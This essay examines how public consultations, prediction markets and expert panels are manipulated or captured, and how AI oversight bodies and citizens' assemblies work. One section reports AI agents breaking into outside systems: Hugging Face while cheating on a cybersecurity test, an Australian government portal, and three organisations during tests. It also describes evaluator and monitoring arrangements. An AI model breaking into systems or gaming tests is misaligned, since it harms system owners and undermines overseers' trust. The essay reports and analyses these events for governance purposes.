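In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had found that nearly 18 million were fake. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* breaks down the fake comments by source.

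| Source | Fake comments |
|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million |
| Unknown | The remainder, under 2 million |

The industry's fake comments supported the repeal and the student's fake comments opposed it, so removing only one set would have made the count even more misleading.

The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its 8.5 million fake comments, or about 49 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The attorney general's report, quoted by Fierce Network, says the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Its lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that the comments used real people's names and personal information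 without their consent.

Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although they had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators that worked on the campaign as contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, about as much as the campaign had cost. They did so four years later, after the companies had already got the net neutrality repeal they wanted.

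The fake comments may have made no difference to the decision. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that the alarm about them is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of the process. A consultation of this kind isn't a vote, so if officials judge comments by their arguments, ten thousand copies of one argument should count no more than a single copy. But the broadband group paid for volume because it expected volume to help. False identities do much more damage on a platform that ranks risks by votes, or when officials treat the number of messages as a measure of public opinion.

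### A flood of emails in Southern California

Officials may have treated messages that way in June 2025, when the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered adding fees to gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered campaigning platform. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

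The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and people who were surprised to hear from the district may have been more likely to answer. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three had forgotten. He also said that AI had not written the letters and that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people.

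Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, claimed CiviClick had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". Klink sells such campaigns, so he has an interest in taking credit. Almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. But the vote was 7 to 5, so the emails could have decided the outcome by changing only one or two members' minds.

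The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents said they had not sent the emails under their names. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports seemingly fake opposition to renewable energy in several parts of the United States.

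Campaigns can misrepresent public opinion even when participants use their real names. University of Melbourne researchers found that more than a quarter of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation included text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry, according to SEATCA, a tobacco-control alliance. The vapers may well have agreed with all of it, but the industry's text reached officials without the declaration of interests that the industry would have had to make.

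### What AI changes

Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) argued that investigators caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were crude, and that AI would make it possible to produce convincing ones in huge numbers. Investigators can automatically group thousands of nearly identical letters, but this is harder if a model writes each one differently.

Evidence of large AI campaigns is still patchy. In *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (2026), Sarwar quotes researchers who say they documented the first large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. But bots had probably done this before. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports a watchdog's claim that a single bot sent 255,000 anti-vaping comments to the FDA in four days.

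Real people using AI for their own cases can also overwhelm an office. An Irish body that hears appeals over access to environmental information stopped accepting them by email in April 2026. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that officials were struggling with long AI-written submissions, some of them inaccurate or irrelevant. One official warned that staff risked missing or misreading the point of very long appeals.

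The office now accepts appeals only by post or through an online form with a word limit. One official pointed out that applicants could still paste AI text into the form, and another worried about people who find websites difficult to use. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals. Its €50 fee probably helps prevent them, since 20,000 fake appeals would cost €1 million. But charging €50 to take part in a consultation would also exclude most of its intended participants.

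Honest use of AI may also change what officials think the public wants. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to comment on proposed rules from 558 federal consultations, then compared the results with what people had written. Between 65% and 82% of the models' ways of arguing and writing matched those of at least one human commenter, but only 18% to 33% of their specific claims did.

The models were also much milder than people. Outright opposition made up 5% of the claims from GPT-5 mini, compared with 30% of human claims. GPT-5 mini argued mostly about procedure and rarely appealed to personal experience. When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed with government or industry more often than with labour unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68%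 of the time and with unions 61%. More recent models may behave differently.

If thousands of workers used a language model that softens complaints to write to a regulator about a dangerous machine, the regulator might receive thousands of polite letters suggesting minor changes to procedure. Officials would then underestimate how strongly the workers objected, even though nobody had manipulated the consultation.

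### Moving a market's price

Economists have often expected manipulation of prediction markets to disappear quickly, because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives other traders a chance to make money by pushing it back. In one experiment with horse-racing bets, the effect of manipulation seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation in 817 markets on Manifold. In each market, they chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five points or leave it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. A second experiment, in markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar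 results.

The effect can last because traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees a market rise from 40% to 45% may assume that the buyer knew something, and raise their own estimate. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders and more activity, or when another platform ran a market on the same question. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effect lasted partly because their bets were small, since a jump of 40 points would have looked much less plausible.

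Under Manifold's pricing rule, such a push can cost little. An automated market maker holds reserves of "yes" and "no" shares, each of which pays 1 unit if its answer is correct. The price of a "yes" share is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, and every trade keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If the market maker starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. Raising it to 55% takes about 106 units, which buy about 201 "yes" shares. If the event has a 50% chance of happening, those shares are worth about 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose about 5 units. If the reserves were ten times as large, the expected loss from the same push would be about 50 units.

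Prediction markets also do little to deter people who want a global catastrophe to look unlikely. A company that wanted to downplay the risk of an AI catastrophe would buy "no" shares. It would profit if the catastrophe didn't happen, and if it did, the lost bet would matter little compared with the company's other losses.

### The cost of capturing a panel or a platform

At 49 cents each, 20,000 fake comments would cost less than $10,000. Capturing a 13-member panel usually takes longer, because an outsider has to influence at least seven specialists or the people who appoint them. An open platform is therefore cheaper to manipulate, but the manipulation is worth less unless votes or message counts determine the result. A captured panel can decide the matter, whereas fake comments only make one side look more popular, and officials may ignore the consultation.

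Crude manipulation is also easier to notice on a platform than on a panel. Staff in Southern California became suspicious because they had never seen so many emails, and hundreds of participants could describe how the European code's organisers had treated them. When a panel is captured, its members may be the only people who know what happened in its meetings. Platforms will lose some of this advantage if AI lets campaigners produce varied comments at a believable pace. The advantage also doesn't extend to private meetings outside the platform, which can be as secret as any panel's.

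Every platform also has a small group of people who set the questions, moderate the discussion and summarise the answers. In the European process, the drafters divided risks into mandatory and optional ones, which gave companies a specific goal to lobby for. Officials decided which popular questions to answer and, according to insiders, sometimes avoided controversial ones. The consultants collected questions before meetings and, insiders said, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

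Anyone who captured these consultants could influence how the drafters understood all 1,000 participants. Adding more participants would not reduce this danger, just as adding members would not protect a panel that one minister appoints. The consultants can be captured in the same ways as an expert panel, including through appointments, funding and future jobs. Flooding gives more power to the people who sort submissions, because officials who can't read 20,000 emails have to rely on them. At least seven US federal agencies now use AI tools to help analyse comments, so the people who choose and instruct those tools have this power too.

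Panel members usually have to sign their conclusions, but the people who run a platform may stay almost invisible. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked Wavestone which tasks the consultants had carried out on the code, the firm declined to answer, citing customer privacy.

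## Decisions that are urgent or rest on secret information

Some decisions about global risks can't wait for a public consultation, and some of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. These are the strongest practical arguments for small expert groups, because they could hold even if an open platform were more accurate and harder to capture. A small group can act quickly when a decision is urgent. It also limits how many people see dangerous evidence, which matters however long the decision takes.

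### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause or enable harm if it spreads, and he distinguishes several kinds. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, can be hazardous. A general idea can be too, because merely knowing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. Drawing attention to published facts can also help an attacker, who would otherwise have to search through many possibilities.

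A participatory platform can do harm by drawing attention to information that is already public. If thousands of people listed the weak points of hospital networks and ranked them by votes, the list would help criminals even if every item had already appeared elsewhere. Leaving out written explanations, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did for pathogens, reduces this danger but prevents participants from checking each other's reasoning.

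Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. The memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common information hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, such as hospitals learning about flaws they need to repair. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to keep it secret.

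### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous information is harder to contain when more people hold it, even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who make a dangerous discovery. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The most optimistic member has in effect decided for everyone, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

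Suppose each of N people has a 5% chance of wrongly judging release safe, their errors are independent, and any of them can release the information. The chance of release is:

1 − 0.95ᴺ

If each person holding the secret information has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five holders, 49% with 13 and 92% with 50. If they all relied on the same evidence and made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. Most real groups probably fall between these two cases.

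The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something useful. Suppose five agencies must all agree before anyone warns hospitals about a software flaw, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly considering the warning too dangerous. The hospitals then have a 23% chance of never receiving the warning.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. These people could share their reasoning, though this might spread the dangerous information. They could demand stronger evidence before acting, because whoever acts is likely to be the person who most overestimates the benefits. Or they could defer to an existing institution, a majority vote or one designated person. If five people held the information and their errors were independent, a majority vote would cut the chance of a wrongful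 release from 23% to about 0.1%.

The principle counts against a lone expert acting on personal judgment, but it doesn't always require a collective decision. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action, though it wouldn't correct that person's own mistakes, and a majority vote did better in the model.

A vote to keep information secret can't work if the people who lose the vote can still publish it. If each member of a 13-person panel has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is about 12%. With 1,000 participants, a leak is almost certain. This is a good reason to show dangerous details to only a few people, whatever rule they use to decide.

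It is less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to people who can release the information would exclude scientists who thought the research too dangerous to begin, as well as the millions of people who might be harmed. Bostrom and colleagues describe arguments for a wider vote but don't settle the question.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's main objection to their own principle of conformity is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed publication, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), they also considered whether conformity might strengthen groups that are already powerful. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history doesn't clearly support the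 principle. Their answer to the historical record is that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that scholars used to be too deferential.

Ellsberg showed the public what its government was doing, which is different from leaking a weapon design that attackers could use. These two kinds of information can be hard to separate. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

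### The dispute over bird-flu research

In 2011, two research teams submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird-flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. Fouchier and Marc Lipsitch later gave widely different estimates of the danger from such research.

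The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which it had set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks, whether the journals should publish the studies. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* lists 23 voting members, who were academic scientists and public health officials, and 18 non-voting members from the government.

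In the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), 22 members of the board signed a defence of its first recommendation. All gave American addresses, and 16 worked at universities or medical schools. The countries where the virus was circulating had no seat on the board, though they had much at stake.

| Date | Group | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | US board | Publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would help others repeat the work (unanimous) |
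| February 2012 | World Health Organization (WHO) meeting | Delay publication, then publish in full |
| March 2012 | US board | Publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full (unanimous) and Fouchier's after further changes (12 to 6) |

The board's advice wasn't binding, but the US health department accepted it each time. In January, researchers agreed to pause certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days and later extended the pause.

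The WHO meeting was small too. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that 22 experts took part, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them. WHO invited people who were involved in the studies or knew about them, according to its *Preliminary Consultation on H5N1 Research Issues* (2012). This made sense for a meeting about technical facts, but gave people with an interest in publication a large role in advising on it.

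In *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, the legal scholar Fidler noted that the participants didn't represent the full range of scientific and security opinion. The American representatives still opposed full publication. The meeting set no deadline for ending the delay and didn't explain who would take part in the broader discussions it called for. Fidler also found it odd to describe the findings as urgent for public health and then postpone sharing them indefinitely.

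In March, the US board met in private to consider revised papers, unpublished data and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone misuse the research soon and could improve outbreak monitoring. They also worried that withholding the findings would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone cause harm, while its benefits would probably take longer.

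The board member Michael Osterholm voted with the minority and accused officials of arranging a one-sided meeting. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) details his complaints, which appeared in a leaked letter. Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* also reported the accusation.

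Osterholm said that the technical experts who addressed the board did similar research and would be affected by its decision. Nobody involved in frontline monitoring spoke, although better monitoring was one of the main arguments for publication. He called the classified briefing incomplete and useless, but said he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive. An NIH official replied that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had failed to comment on the draft agenda, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

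The board's members had new evidence, so their change of mind doesn't show that anyone captured the board. But outsiders couldn't examine all of that evidence, and they learned of Osterholm's complaints only because someone leaked his letter. Publishing the vote and the minority's reasons at least let outsiders see that a third of the voting members disagreed, and why.

The members also had fewer options than they had expected. In December, the government had said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. The participants at the WHO meeting then rejected this plan as unworkable. CTV News reported that US export-control laws would have made it impossible to share the details if the journals left them out. One member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to leave the details out. Some members may therefore have voted for full publication partly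 because the alternative would also have kept the findings from health officials.

The small group was not especially quick either. Four months passed between its first recommendation and 20 April 2012, when NIH's *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012) announced that the government had accepted its second. The case provides much stronger support for limiting access to dangerous details than for leaving urgent decisions to a few specialists.

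### Who stopped the AI companies' work

AI companies faced more urgent decisions in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

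OpenAI also learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Some delay is reasonable while a company finds out what happened and closes the hole, but the owners of the affected systems can't protect themselves until somebody tells them.

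The companies also decided for themselves when to pause training or withhold a model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing some of its training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model after internal safety tests. The people deciding had evidence that almost nobody outside the companies had seen.

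A company can stop a training run much faster than it can organise a consultation. Suppose an agent has escaped its test environment, and each day it runs carries a 1% chance of a serious attack. If the company consulted for 30 days before stopping the agent, the chance of at least one attack would be 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). If it stopped the agent first, it would avoid most of that danger but lose a month's work.

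This is a strong argument for letting a few people stop an activity, but a much weaker one for letting the same people restart it, because there is usually time to consult others once the agent is off. False alarms also do harm, especially if rivals keep working, but a company can usually reverse a pause. Governments need to be more careful with emergency powers, which can create a response risk by outlasting the emergency.

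### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
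- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. It also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Companies could therefore use different auditors and tests, which would make their results hard to compare.

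At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies said they would form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't ensure that an auditor can publish an unwelcome result or stop a release.

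A government task force may add more when it reports on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the report is due within 120 days of the task force's creation on 4 October, by early February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. These evaluators would see secret evidence without making it public, so the value of the pledges depends largely on who chooses them, what they can see and what they may publish.

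Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. It would pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, reported by Tom's Guide, that anyone doing this work should have no other major commercial ties to the company under review.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Some of that information may be needed to judge how dangerous a model is.

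On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they normally can't see the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

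OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

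Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators, because promised access is less useful if employees are afraid to answer questions. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

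Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. But bank examiners get their authority from the government, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people can't audit a whole AI company because they would struggle to keep up with its internal documents.

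Better access doesn't solve the scientific problems either. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often fail to predict how a model will behave outside them. METR now works inside both companies, which may help it recognise problems common to both. But if METR's methods miss a danger at one company, they may well miss it at the other.

### Keeping secrets without avoiding scrutiny

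Companies and governments can let more people check their decisions without publishing everything, for example by giving selected reviewers clearance to see the secret evidence. The bird-flu board had such access, but according to Osterholm, officials limited what it heard by choosing the speakers. Cleared reviewers would be harder to steer if they could request documents, call their own witnesses and publish their disagreements. Someone other than the company or agency under review should choose the reviewers.

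Cleared reviewers don't all have to be specialists. Hospital managers could judge how much disruption a cyberattack would cause without learning how to carry it out. Including many reviewers is harder, since each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

Graded access addresses that problem by letting some people see more than others. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level make narrow checks and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level learn more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only group at the highest level.

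A similar scheme could serve the public. People deciding whether a risk is acceptable may need to know that a model can break into a typical hospital network in 30% of attempts, but they don't need to know how. The scheme works less well when the general conclusion is itself dangerous to reveal. The bird-flu dispute also shows that officials must settle the legal rules for sharing secrets before they need them.

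Graded access can also hide information that shouldn't be secret. A company may withhold a fact because it would help attackers, because it would help competitors or because it is embarrassing. Danger is a reason to limit the number of reviewers, and commercial value is a reason to stop them from passing the information to rivals, but embarrassment isn't a good reason for either restriction. If the company alone decides which reason applies, outsiders can't check its choice.

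When decisions are urgent, people can agree in public beforehand on what will trigger action. For example, a regulator could consult widely for six months and then require a company to stop training if an AI agent enters an outside computer system without permission. A few engineers would apply the rule within minutes, and restarting would require approval from reviewers with security clearance. The public would take no part in the emergency response, but it would already have helped decide how much risk to accept.

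A trigger only works if someone reliably detects the event. A company that watches its own agents might miss an intrusion or interpret the rule narrowly, so outsiders would need access to the monitoring records. A new danger could also fall outside the rule, so the people in charge would still need the power to stop an activity in such cases.

Compulsory review afterwards would make that discretion safer. The law could require a company to preserve its records, give them to independent reviewers within 30 days of an emergency decision and publish a version without dangerous details within a year. Sealed records of individual votes would also let researchers look for patterns, much as Pham-Kanter did with the votes of drug advisers. A company might prefer a fine to an embarrassing disclosure, and review can't undo a catastrophe. It is most useful after near misses and mistaken pauses, which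 reviewers can study before the next emergency.

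## What citizens' assemblies can contribute

A rule for stopping dangerous AI systems has to specify how much danger is too much. A regulator would face the same question about a free chatbot that gives legal advice. Suppose that out of every 1,000 users, 900 get help they couldn't otherwise afford, and the other 100 lose cases they would have won. Lawyers and engineers can check those numbers, but they can't calculate whether the gains to the 900 justify the losses to the 100. Some people might change their answer if most of the 100 were recent immigrants.

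Kieslich and colleagues asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about AI legal advice and about AI mediation, in which a system proposes a settlement in place of a human judge. Respondents thought of a wide variety of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other. German and European law don't require anyone to seek the public's views on such trade-offs. A citizens' assembly gives people evidence, time and discussion that a survey doesn't.

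### How an assembly works

France held one of the largest assemblies so far, the Citizens' Convention for Climate. It followed the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, which began partly over a planned increase in the carbon tax. The prime minister asked 150 randomly chosen people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Thirty social scientists observed the sessions, and *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened.

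The organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers and reached 11,400 people. From those willing to take part, they selected 190 who roughly matched the population in age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. This is called stratification. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for an assembly of 100, and 60% of them have degrees, compared with 30% of the population. The organisers would draw 30 members from the 600 graduates and 70 from the other 400 volunteers.

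Stratification corrects only for the characteristics that organisers measure. The French organisers set no quota for attitudes to climate change, and members were more concerned about the environment than the public, and more trusting of other people. The quotas weren't filled exactly either. Managers and professionals made up 14% of the members but 9% of the population, while skilled industrial workers made up 8% of the members and 13% of the population.

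Members received €84 a day, plus help with childcare and lost income. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, and the work went through several stages:

- Briefing. Climate scientists explained the problem during the first weekend.
- Questioning. Members heard from outside experts and questioned them.
- Small groups. The organisers assigned members at random to groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption, where professional facilitators led the discussions.
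- Drafting. Between weekends, technical advisers assessed the groups' ideas and lawyers turned them into legal language. Members then revised the results.
- Voting. Any amendment with the support of 20 members went to a vote. At the last weekend, the whole convention voted on the proposals by simple majority.
- Report. The convention sent the government 149 proposals in a report of 460 pages.

The whole process cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per member.

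### What changed during the French convention

Many members said publicly that the opening talk by climate scientist Valérie Masson-Delmotte had radically changed their attitude to climate change. Near the end of the assembly, 92% of the 65 members who answered a survey named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that taking part in a national climate assembly can increase people's knowledge and encourage sustainable behaviour.

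Opinion moved most visibly on the carbon tax. At the first weekend, 72 of 136 members surveyed supported an increase. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted economists who were discussing the tax's advantages and disadvantages, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The convention never returned to the subject. At the last weekend, 57% of those voting favoured waiting five years before discussing an increase, and 28% were against waiting.

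The members clearly didn't just adopt the organisers' agenda, which had included the tax. It is less clear that they changed their minds by weighing evidence, because a few people had cut the discussion short. Giraudet and colleagues also noticed that members had little training in how to deliberate and sometimes talked over each other without the facilitators stepping in.

Members approved 43 of the 44 blocks of measures in the final proposals, rejecting only a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28. A lower speed limit on motorways passed with 60%, and every other approved block received at least 85%. These votes may overstate members' agreement, because each member had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures. Members also voted on whole blocks, so someone who disliked one measure could not reject it without rejecting the rest of its block, and a vote in favour counted as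 support for every measure in it.

### The fate of the 149 proposals

President Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. After the convention, he accepted 146 of them and rejected three: a 4% tax on dividends, the lower speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government then rewrote many of the accepted proposals in a climate bill. IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* describes the bill as one of several instruments the government used to carry out the proposals.

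Counts of how many proposals survived differ. European Alternatives, an activist organisation, counted only 15 that the government had effectively implemented. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, and *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) give higher counts.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
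|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

By both counts, most proposals had some effect, and the government changed most of those it used. The counts don't measure how much the changes mattered, because a weakened proposal might keep nearly all of its benefit or almost none. A simple count also gives a rule about advertising the same weight as compulsory home renovation. The government estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target, and France's High Council on Climate suggested that even this was too optimistic.

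Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more likely to adopt detailed proposals. They also found that some of the convention's ideas had not been part of the political debate before it began. The European Climate Foundation, which funds a network that supports climate assemblies, commissioned the study, and Graham Smith, who co-wrote it, coordinates that network.

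The members were much less impressed when they met again in February 2021, and gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them gave zero to both the overall response and many individual measures, regardless of how far the government had followed those measures, so some of the votes were probably protests. Members still gave 7.6 out of 10 when asked how much citizens' assemblies could improve democratic life.

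Nobody could enforce Macron's promise, and parliament was free to amend or reject the bill. A referendum would have given the public the final say. In Ireland, three referendums followed citizens' assemblies, and in two of them voters agreed with the assembly. The French members could ask for referendums, but they voted against holding them on their technical proposals. Some thought the public would be less informed than they were, some expected people to vote for or against Macron instead of the proposals, and others didn't want to campaign.

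They may have missed an opportunity. In surveys of the public, more than 65% supported each measure the convention considered for a referendum, although support could have fallen during a campaign.

### A lottery for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to be a citizens' assembly for all of humanity. Civil society groups brought together 100 people to discuss how to address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, the participants met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. All but two stayed until the end.

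No list of the world's population exists, so the organisers chose 100 points on a map at random, using NASA data on population density to make crowded areas more likely to come up (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The points fell in 49 countries and territories, including 18 in China and 18 in India. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates. A second lottery chose one candidate per point so that the group matched the world's population in gender, age, education and opinion of climate change. UNA-UK reports that 70% of the members earned $10 a day or less.

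The second stage was less random than the first. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) found in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that some local organisers recruited friends or relatives of friends, although the rules required more distance. They did so because Covid-19 lockdowns prevented them from knocking on doors, and one organiser in Latin America thought it was too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

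Members talked in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, a notetaker and often a translator. English was the common language, and the quality of translation varied, so some members may not have been able to express their views fully. Power cuts and poor internet connections also kept interrupting people. A committee of experts chose the question and prepared the briefing booklet. Other experts gave evidence in recorded videos, so members had little chance to question them, and several came to see the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly was better at helping people learn than at getting them to deliberate.

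The researchers also found that a varied membership didn't produce an equally varied debate. When the organisers chose the members, 32% of them didn't think climate change was a global crisis, yet nobody denied climate change in the discussions they studied. Members also said little about adapting to a warmer climate, and nobody argued that economic growth itself was the problem. What the sceptics learned may have persuaded them, or they may have kept quiet because the question and the booklet both presupposed a crisis.

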